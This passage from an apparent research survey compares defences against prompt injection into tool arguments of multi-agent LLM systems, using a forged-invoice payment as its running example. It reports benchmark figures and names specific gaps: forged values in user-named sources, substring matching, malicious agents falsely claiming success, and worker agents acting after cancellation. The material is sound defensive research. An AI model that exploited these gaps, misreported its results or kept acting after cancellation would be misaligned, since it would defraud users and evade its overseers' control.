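The researchers' system, IntentFlow, compares each authority-bearing argument with the user's request as well as with its source. It sits between the agent and its tools:

1. A language model turns the request into an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorised. It contains the action and the expected recipients, file paths, dates and so on.
2. Ordinary code looks up the names that people use in requests. One register maps aliases such as "my manager" to e-mail addresses, and another maps the names of databases and services to their endpoints, the network addresses where they receive calls.
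3. The code traces each argument to the request, an internal document, a document with planted text, a mixture of these or an unknown source.
4. It tests each argument, and the strictest verdict decides whether the call runs, goes to the user for confirmation or stops.
5. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved call, and calculates it again just before the tool runs. If the two differ, the call does not run.

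The test in step 4 has two parts. A value v for argument a is safe if

IntentAuthorises(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

where I is the contract and P the policy on sources. A value passes the first part if it matches the contract or appears word for word in the request. For the payment above, the contract would list SUP-0138, so SUP-0207 would fail. Content arguments face a weaker test and may take their text from documents.

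An argument passes the word-for-word rule if it matches any fragment of the request. If the user writes manager@company.com, the address ager@company.com also passes.

### What the request adds to provenance

Ameur and colleagues tested 200 attacks, each paired with a legitimate version of the same task. Every test used a ready-made call, so the results measure the checks and not the agent:

| Check | Attacks that got through | Legitimate calls allowed |
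|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Provenance only | 101 | 200 |
| Intent only | 74 | 200 |
| Intent and provenance | 48 | 200 |
| Full IntentFlow, with checks on database queries and endpoints | 24 | 200 |

The researchers report that the rate fell from 50.5% with provenance alone to 12.0% with the full system. The user's intent accounts for only part of this drop. Adding the contract to provenance lowers the rate to 24%, and code that inspects database queries accounts for the rest.

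None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded against the full system. All 24 successful attacks placed text in a content argument, such as an e-mail's subject or the contents of a file. The 12% success rate therefore depends on the share of attacks that targeted content arguments, and a larger share would have raised it.

A second test used 50 values that were trusted but unauthorised:

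| Check | Attacks that got through | Legitimate calls allowed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 | 50 |
| Intent only | 2 | 50 |
| Value must appear word for word in the request | 0 | 34 |
| Full IntentFlow | 0 | 50 |

The third row is the researchers' simplified version of CaMeL. It rejected 16 legitimate calls because the user had referred to a person or endpoint by an alias, which IntentFlow could look up. The two attacks in the second row succeeded because the benchmark's own contracts wrongly listed the attacker's endpoint. IntentFlow's endpoint register caught both, but there might be no second check to catch a supplier wrongly listed in a payment contract.

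### What the experimenters supplied

These results rely on oracle labels. The experimenters provided correct contracts, marked which documents contained planted text, and declared the role of every argument.

Ameur and colleagues partly tested the first of these. When GPT-4o mini wrote the contracts for all 400 tasks, no decision changed. They take this as a sign that the tasks were too easy to test contract writing, not as evidence that the model writes accurate contracts.

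Identifying the arguments' roles is a bigger problem. On 150 arguments from six outside connectors, the software failed to identify 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, and an argument missed this way skips the strict check. As a rough estimate, if the same share of the 134 attacks had skipped that check and succeeded, the overall attack success rate would have been about 29% instead of 12%. The invoice company can avoid this problem by declaring the roles of its three arguments by hand, but the prototype has no payment tool. It covers only e-mail, calendars, files and database queries.

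In a small test with a live agent, GPT-4o mini proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. In 16 of those cases, the instruction and the false value were in separate documents. IntentFlow allowed 48 of 50 legitimate tasks, all of them e-mail requests.

### Accepting only what the user wrote

*CapLite* presents a stricter design that needs no model-written contract. Fixed rules classify each argument by its name and schema, and treat it as authority-bearing unless it is free text, a date, a yes-or-no setting or a choice from a list. A planning model then sees only the request and the tools' descriptions, and commits to a list of calls that change something. Other parts of the system can read outside material to fill gaps in those calls, but cannot add a call to the list. Before each call runs, ordinary code checks that every authority-bearing value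 either appears in the request or that the user has confirmed it.

The match must be exact, because a substring search would find the 1 in 100 and accept a payment of 1 when the request mentions only 100. However, the code does not check what the user said about the value. If a request says to pay SUP-0138 but not SUP-0207, both identifiers appear in it, and only the planning model's interpretation of the sentence determines which one to pay.

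No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked runs of AgentDojo tasks across 15 open-weight models. The researchers also tested eight of the models with parts of the design removed. Without the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add calls after reading outside material, 53 succeeded, because an injected call can use values the user mentioned for another purpose.

CapLite reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 59.4% with no defence to 28.1%. The researchers attribute most of the drop to poor planning by small models, but stronger models also completed far fewer tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two largest tested, fell from 90.7% to 42.3%. One reason is that the committed plan is a plain list of at most ten calls, which cannot repeat a step for each item found.

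### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

ToolFence, the system by Li and colleagues, also sets permissions before any untrusted text arrives, but it allows a value to come from a source that the user named. An isolated model reads the request and the tools' schemas and writes a list of permitted actions. For each argument, it chooses one of three rules:

| Rule | What the value must match | Invoice example |
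|---|---|---|
| Attested | An exact value in the request or a trusted record | The user types the supplier and the amount |
| Derived | The output of a particular tool, used in this session | "Pay the bill in this file" |
| Free | Nothing | The memo |

Each permission is also tied to a stage in the task and has a limit on how often the agent can use it. Without this limit, a second, identical payment would pass any test that checks only its values. IntentFlow checks each call separately, so it doesn't protect against such repeats.

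If the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, another isolated model can add it. Ordinary code then checks the call against the new permission.

With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. The comparison with CapLite shows how much less work it prevented, although the models differ:

| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | No defence | New defence | CaMeL in the same test |
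|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite, average of 15 models | 59.4% | 28.1% | 24.9% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 64.3% | 43.1% |

ToolFence took 1.6 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 13 times as long. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL.

In a test of mixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, removing the rules for arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24%. Removing the model that adds permissions had almost no effect on attack success but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. However, that model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad when attackers spread a false justification over several records. In a benchmark of such long attacks, the defence reduced attack success with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%.

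For invoices, the derived rule has the same gap as AuthorityFlow. It blocks a false account that arrives in a message from another source, but accepts one that the attacker wrote into the bill the user named.

Checking an argument against the user's request does not help when the user has already been deceived. In one of ToolFence's tests, all five unauthorised calls that got through came from a single task in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

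### When the request leaves out the value

"Pay this month's invoices" contains no supplier, account or amount. It does not even give the number of payments, which CapLite's planner needs in order to commit to its calls, and ToolFence in order to set a limit. A system can respond in four ways:

| Response | What settles the account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | A protected supplier register | Somebody must maintain the register and approve new suppliers |
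| Accept a source the user named | The invoice itself | A forged invoice passes |
| Ask for confirmation | The user | Time, and the user's mistakes |
| Refuse | Nothing | Genuine invoices go unpaid |

A register works only if outsiders cannot add to it. CapLite considered accepting a record's identifier whenever the record's name matched a phrase in the request. It rejected the idea after an attack that planted a second record with the same name succeeded in 23 of 103 runs. Matching names also did little for ordinary tasks, changing the completion rate by between −2.1 and +3.1 percentage points. A payment system should therefore look up "Acme" only among suppliers that the company has approved.

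Accepting a value based on a named source can work if the system also checks how the value relates to that source. Wang and colleagues removed AuthorityFlow's two checks one at a time. Removing the check that the source is allowed to settle the fact raised attack success from 9% to 62.5%, and removing the check that the source supports the value raised it to 28.5%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a similar test for values such as file identifiers. A value passes if the request fixes it, if a chain of successful lookups that suits the task leads to it, or if it is a default that gives the agent no extra authority.

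Refusing unclear calls also blocks legitimate ones, as IntentFlow's test of endpoints shows most clearly. When the system blocked every endpoint it could not match to the request, it stopped all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate calls. When it asked the user about unclear cases instead, it allowed 28 legitimate calls and still stopped every attack. The test assumed that the user always answered correctly.

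In CapLite's evaluation, by contrast, nobody answers the system's questions, and each one counts as a failure. These questions account for only 8–12% of its failures on ordinary tasks. CapLite would do worse on invoices, because nearly every payment has an account or amount that is missing from the request.

For the invoice company, the best option may be to fill in the details of the request before either agent opens an e-mail. Ordinary code could use the company's own purchase orders to expand "this month's invoices" into a list of suppliers and maximum amounts. The checks could then compare tool arguments against that list, and a person would review only invoices without a matching order.

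### How reliable is a confirmation?

A user can judge a payment only from what the screen shows. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared an approval screen on which the agent described its own action with one on which trusted code displayed the call's actual arguments and marked the agent's explanation as untrusted.

In one example, the agent e-mailed a report to the user's boss as requested, but added a blind copy to an attacker and did not mention it. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the agent's description of the call, but all refused when a trusted screen showed them the real call. Over all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted screen, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

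*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to web browsers. The system reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, then compares them again with the outgoing request. Attacks that had succeeded at least 68% of the time stopped working, and agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The study used simulated approvers.

Real people seem less careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who reviewed each action separately approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%).

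In IntentFlow's test of 50 trusted-but-unauthorised values, the version that asks for confirmation sent 40 to the user, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. If users approved them at the rate in Yan's study, about 16 attacks would succeed. The comparison is rough because Yan's participants judged whole actions that were out of place, rather than a single wrong value in an expected action.

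Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not make participants stricter. They let through 60% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them.

A user can also approve a source once instead of approving each call that depends on it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of an e-mail containing ten tasks, where the user can either approve the e-mail once or approve ten actions separately. On AgentDojo, an agent that could choose between these options and plan around the security rules needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. Approving the whole e-mail is dangerous for invoices, because if the e-mail is forged, the user also approves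 the account number in it.

Even with a perfectly accurate screen, the user cannot tell whose account GB82WEST12345698765432 is. It would help more to show that the company has never paid this account, or that the supplier's last payment went to a different account. The system by Kodathala and colleagues flags first-time recipients.

### Binding the approval to the call

Approval protects a payment only if the approved call is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules for remote payments have a similar requirement. The code that authorises a payment must be tied to the payee and amount, and changing either makes the code invalid.

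Agent software often lacks this protection. The researchers could test for it in eight approval mechanisms from common agent frameworks. Three tied the approval to the call, and one did so partly. In the other four, the executed call could differ from the approved one.

IntentFlow's hash closes this gap:

h = SHA-256(canonical(tool, arguments))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and "canonical" means the code first writes the call in one fixed form. Suppose the user approves `pay_invoice("SUP-0138", 400, "invoice 2217")`. If the paying agent later changes SUP-0138 to SUP-0207, or 400 to 4,000, the hash changes and the call stops.

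A single agent can get approval and execute the call moments later in the same program. When there are two agents, the reading agent's side may obtain the approval, and the paying agent then writes the call again from a message. The paying agent might misread a digit or take the account from a different paragraph, as in the earlier example of a summary that mentions two accounts. Checking the hash reveals the change even if nobody knows which agent caused it.

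Several details determine whether this works between agents:

- **Who calculates the hash.** Anyone can calculate a hash, so it does not prove that somebody approved the call. IntentFlow uses the same trusted program at both ends. If the payment tool belongs to another system, it needs a signed approval or access to the approver's record.
- **How the code writes numbers.** Kodathala and colleagues found a design in which three of five sample decimals would produce different hashes in another programming language. This blocks good calls instead of allowing bad ones, and a payment system can avoid it by counting whole pence.
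- **How often an approval works.** Two identical payments have the same hash. In *Agenra* (2026), each permit covers one exact call and works once, even if the tool then fails.
- **What the values refer to.** A hash of SUP-0138 stays the same if somebody changes that supplier's account. The approved record should therefore include the account number as well.

The parts of an approval also have to be checked together. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proves that checking each part separately can accept a call that combines genuine parts of different approvals. For example, if one approval covers £400 to payee SUP-0138 and another covers £9,000 to SUP-0207, separate checks on payee and amount could allow a payment of £9,000 to SUP-0138. Checking a hash of the whole call would prevent this, because the hash would not match either approval.

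Kodathala and colleagues use a gateway that stores the approved call and gives the agent only an approval number. When the agent returns the number, the gateway executes the stored call, so the call is not rewritten.

### What has to cross the handoff

To check a payment against the request, the mediator needs four things, and the handoff in the invoice system can lose or change any of them:

| What the mediator needs | What can go wrong without it |
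|---|---|
| The user's original request, or a contract made directly from it | The reading agent's summary adds a supplier or drops a limit |
| The source of each value | A forged account looks the same as one from the register |
| The finished call | The paying agent changes a value after the check |
| A single-use approval tied to that call, if a person had to confirm it | The paying agent reuses an approval for another payment |

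The user's request should reach the mediator directly, not through the reading agent, which has read the attacker's e-mail. In tests by Xu and colleagues, rules made from the original request also worked better outside the team than when agents passed them along.

The company can check the arguments before or after the handoff. If it checks them before, code should build the complete call from the reading agent's structured output, store it, and send the paying agent only an approval number. The paying agent then decides little except when to pay. If the company checks them after the handoff, the paying agent can still adjust the call, but the mediator needs the user's request and the sources of the values along with the values themselves.

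*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out that proof tied to a request does not guarantee that the same request will run. When one agent delegates to another, a good check at the end of the chain is not enough, because each step also has to prove that it stayed within the authority it received. The paper's prototype leaves both problems open.

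## How far can limits on delegated authority contain a bad argument?

If a forged value passes every check and the paying agent is about to call `pay_invoice` with it, the damage depends on what that agent is allowed to do. If it can pay anyone any amount, the attacker can ask for everything in the account. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes this problem in a service that holds several customers' data and lets a model specify the customer. One successful injection can reach every customer whose data the user may see, even if the user was working on only one.

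Surapani and colleagues argue for limiting an agent's authority at several levels, including the tools it can see, the values it can use and the permissions a sub-agent receives. The limits on sub-agents matter most here because they still apply after an agent has accepted a false message.

### How permissions narrow

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a design called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), in which authority passes from a user to an agent and then to other agents. Each of them has a scope

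S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When an agent delegates work, ordinary code combines its scope S₁ with the scope S₂ that the company has set for the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

APC uses code to calculate what the recipient may do. The recipient gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, and every prohibition from either one applies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a language model narrowed the rules at each handoff instead, and it often removed permissions that later agents needed.

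APC also has six budgets, which limit the length of the chain, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computation. None is a sum of money, but a payment limit can narrow in the same way if the code takes the lower of two values.

Suppose a coordinating agent has authority for this week's invoices and delegates the payments:

| | Coordinator's scope | Paying agent's role | Paying agent's scope this week |
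|---|---|---|---|
| Payees | SUP-0112, SUP-0138, SUP-0207 | SUP-0138, SUP-0207, SUP-0311 | SUP-0138, SUP-0207 |
| Actions | Read, pay, send e-mail | Pay | Pay |
| Data | Invoices, payroll | Invoices | Invoices |
| Forbidden pairs | Read payroll and send e-mail | Edit the supplier register and pay | Both pairs |
| Payment ceiling | £10,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

The paying agent cannot pay SUP-0311 this week, although its role normally allows it to, and it cannot pay anyone £6,000. No message from the reading agent can change these limits.

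The paying agent's authority has to come from the coordinator, not the reading agent. The reading agent cannot make payments, so if the paying agent inherited its authority from that agent, it could not pay anyone. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) likewise lets one agent send another information without giving it any authority.

Muruaga proves that the potential damage never grows along a chain. Each agent's resources are a subset of those of the agent above it, its spending ceiling is no higher, and the amount already spent counts towards that ceiling. If the coordinator has already spent £3,000, the paying agent has £2,000 left of its £5,000. This shared total stops an agent from splitting a large payment into several that each fall within a schema's limit.

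The proof allows authority to stay the same at every step, so the company still has to choose how much to remove. By default, APC lowers the damage ceiling by 30% per handoff, which can be too restrictive. In Muruaga's example, sending an external e-mail has a damage score of 0.78. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1, the first agent's ceiling is 0.7, so it cannot send one.

### Where the limits come from

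A list of permitted payees helps only if the attacker cannot influence it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines agents whose software condenses long conversations into summaries. It describes a failure in which the system derived a permission after such a summary and enforced it correctly, but the permission named the attacker. The invoice company should therefore take its list from the supplier register rather than from an agent's account of the conversation.

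One unnecessary permission can undo much of the protection. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system of narrowing permissions on 45 scripted attacks. The system stopped all 45 when each task had only the permissions it needed, but 30 succeeded when the researchers added one external web address "for convenience".

Authority also has to end when the task does. In five of the other tests, the user cancelled a task, but a worker agent then tried to finish it. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts because the destinations were still on the list. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts because cancelling a permission also cancels every permission derived from it. If the company discovers a forged invoice and stops the coordinator, a payment waiting in the paying agent's queue should fail too.

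### Forbidden combinations

Some attacks combine actions that are harmless on their own. An agent may need to read confidential files for one part of a task and send external e-mail for another, but together these permissions let it leak the files. APC keeps a history of the whole session outside the agents and checks each new action against it. The history covers all the agents in the chain, so one agent cannot read a file and have another send it out.

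In the invoice example, the ban on editing the register and paying in the same session blocks one kind of attack by forged e-mail. If the e-mail leads an agent to change a supplier's account number, the paying agent cannot use the new number in that session. It could still use the number in the next session, because APC starts a new history each time. Muruaga lists attacks spread over several sessions as a limitation.

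Muruaga proves that this method prevents every prohibited outcome if each outcome requires at least two types of action and the list forbids at least one pair of those types. The code must also check actions one at a time, or two agents could each take half of a forbidden pair at the same moment. The proof is simple, because the first action of a pair is always in the history when the code checks the second. Writing a complete list and sorting every tool into the right type is harder. In one benchmark, two tools for exporting data counted as ordinary "write" tools, and attacks that used them got through.

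A ban on making payments after reading e-mail can't be used to stop a forged invoice, because the agents have to do both to provide the service.

### What Bounded Agents stopped

Muruaga tested APC on all 1,054 InjecAgent cases without running a language model. The test assumed that the agent had already obeyed the attacker and checked whether APC would allow the harmful action:

| Restrictions | Data theft, 544 cases | Direct harm, 510 cases | All cases |
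|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list of forbidden pairs | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |

The difference between the columns follows from how Zhan and colleagues designed the attacks. To steal data, the agent has to retrieve it and then send it to the attacker, so APC can forbid that pair of actions. Direct harm takes a single action, such as transferring $3,000 to a given account for a supposed mortgage payment. About 308 of these attacks remained possible. Muruaga says stopping them requires checks on the arguments, which APC leaves to other systems.

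A second test used AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the researcher's code inserted the attacker's call, and APC then allowed or blocked it. APC reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the environment and the tool, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings.

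Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded against APC. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as one the user had requested. Twelve of these created calendar events and two changed scheduled bank payments. The bank cases are closest to the forged invoice, because a permitted type of action served the attacker's purpose.

The result for bank transfers is weak evidence that APC can recognise a wrong payee, even though it looks better, falling from 75% to zero. Muruaga attributes the result to forbidden combinations, which depend on the types of action in a session and not on account numbers. A ban that stops a transfer to the attacker would therefore also stop a genuine transfer at the same point in the session. This may partly explain why banking lost more legitimate work than any other environment when APC refused every action that needed approval, though Muruaga gives no separate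 results for tasks that required a transfer.

### What inserting the attack call tests

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a correct sequence of tool calls for each attacker goal in AgentDojo, and Muruaga's code inserts calls from these sequences. The results therefore do not depend on whether the model resists the attack. A low score cannot simply mean that the model ignored the planted text, a common problem in tests of strong models. For the same reason, the results do not show how often an attacker would succeed against a working agent.

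The undefended rate was below 100% because AgentDojo checks the final state of the environment. An inserted call can run without achieving the attacker's goal, for example if the agent has not yet found the data to be stolen.

Inserting the attack early does not make the test easier for APC's forbidden pairs, because the history only gets longer and a later attack would face at least as many of them. But the test does not cover an attacker who reacts to refusals or mixes harmful calls with legitimate ones over many steps. Muruaga designed 23 further attacks with full knowledge of the system, and the outcomes were as expected from its design, including the success of an attack split between sessions. Nobody outside the project has tried to break the system.

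The main gap for tool-argument injection is that the code adds a call, whereas the forged invoice changes one value in a call the user wanted.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence about handoffs, since both were built around a single agent. The evidence for narrowing comes from 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. APC gave the expected answer in all of them, which mainly confirms that the code follows the design. On AgentDojo, Muruaga compared APC with Progent, an earlier system that sets permissions for individual tools. Both stopped every attack in the environments available for the comparison, and their completion rates differed by at most two percentage points in the two environments reported. APC's extra mechanisms for chains of agents therefore made no visible difference in this test.

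### The cost in completed work

Muruaga measured utility with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal:

| Environment | No defence | APC, risky actions refused | APC, simulated human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all pairs, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when software simulated a person who approved them. Real approvers would take time and sometimes make mistakes.

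Speed is a much smaller concern. On an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the model or any network delay.

### Adding the argument to the permission

A permission can also restrict where a value comes from. In AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, an agent needs a signed permission for each call. Their example permission for `send_money` allows one call, expires after 30 seconds and requires the agent to have checked the balance. It also rejects a payee that appears only in untrusted text. Like PACT without a certificate, it would therefore block payment to a genuine supplier whose account details arrive only by e-mail. An agent can pass the permission to a second agent, but the second agent cannot get more calls or time than the original permission allows.

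Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that limiting an agent's scope is not enough when an attacker changes the arguments of a legitimate call. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced attack success from 33.2% to zero, while completion of attack-free tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy had not marked for checking, and others used values from fields it had not labelled as untrusted. These figures combine the effects of permissions and source checks, so they do not show how much each contributes.

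### Kaer and changes of plan

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, address a different way for a bad message to gain authority. When an agent reports that its part of a task has failed, the orchestrator often writes a new plan. A malicious agent can use such a report to request new steps, such as running a script that another agent has permission to run.

Kaer lets agents communicate only through the orchestrator. A failed agent can describe the problem only by choosing from a fixed list, which includes "information not found" and "capability not granted". The planner never receives the agent's own words, and it can change the unfinished part of the plan in only seven ways, such as adding a step or reassigning one to another agent. Code then checks that the new plan uses only permitted tools and sends results only to permitted agents.

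The researchers wrote 14 tasks that cannot go entirely to plan, then made the agent that reads files malicious. They ran 820 attacks on each combination of system and model. Magentic-One has no defence, while ControlValve restricts which agents can act and in what order:

| Model | Attacks stopped by Magentic-One / ControlValve / Kaer | Tasks completed without an attack, same order |
|---|---|---|
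| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.0% / 69.8% / 92.3% | 91.4% / 54.3% / 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.8% / 80.4% / 88.0% | 78.6% / 34.3% / 65.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.1% / 78.7% / 79.9% | 84.3% / 54.3% / 41.4% |

Kaer stopped the most attacks with every model, but with DeepSeek its lead over ControlValve was small and it completed fewer tasks. The completion rates come from only 14 tasks, each repeated five times.

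Another version of Kaer kept the permission checks but let agents describe failures in their own words. With Sol, it stopped 75.7% of attacks instead of 92.3%. Restricting what agents could write to the planner therefore stopped attacks that the permission checks allowed, because many harmful plans were within the agents' permissions.

In most of the remaining attacks, the malicious agent claimed success rather than reporting a failure, and the orchestrator passed its output to the next agent. A forged account number would be passed on the same way, since the reading agent would report a successful extraction. Kaer does not inspect the arguments of permitted calls, and Mallick and colleagues exclude misuse of such calls from their threat model.

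Another experiment added a language model to check each successful result. When the malicious agent always claimed success, this raised the share of attacks stopped from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. The checker receives the task, the instructions, the output and any earlier results that the agent received. If the reading agent opened the e-mail itself, the checker would not receive the e-mail and could not compare the account numbers.

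Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, represent delegation as a network of relationships between people, agents and resources. An agent can use a resource only if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who has access, and if its current session covers that resource. They prove that agents cannot gain access in any other way. Their experiments measure speed but include no attacks. Typical checks took under 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 recorded relationships.

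### The wrong permitted supplier

Suppose SUP-0138 has sent an invoice for £4,000, but the false-merger attack leads the agents to pay SUP-0207 instead. Both suppliers are on the paying agent's list, the amount is below its £5,000 ceiling, paying is its job, and no forbidden combination has occurred. The permissions that allow the company to pay SUP-0207 on other days also allow this payment.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit for data leaks. A system that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot distinguish a harmless message from one containing secrets if the two are otherwise identical. An attacker who can read a permitted destination can therefore receive secrets through it. In their tests, the secrets leaked through public comments that the agents were supposed to write on code. Searching all outgoing text for the secrets stopped these leaks but also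 blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

A payment ceiling limits the loss because it restricts the amount paid. The company could still lose up to £5,000 in this session, and up to £5,000 more in each later session until somebody notices. If it sets the ceiling below the total of its genuine invoices, some of them will go unpaid.

The company could instead issue a separate permission for each invoice, such as one payment of £4,000 to SUP-0138. This would block the payment to SUP-0207, but whoever issues the permission must already know which supplier is owed the money. If that information comes from a purchase order, the permission ensures that the payment matches the order. If it comes from the reading agent, the permission may name SUP-0207.
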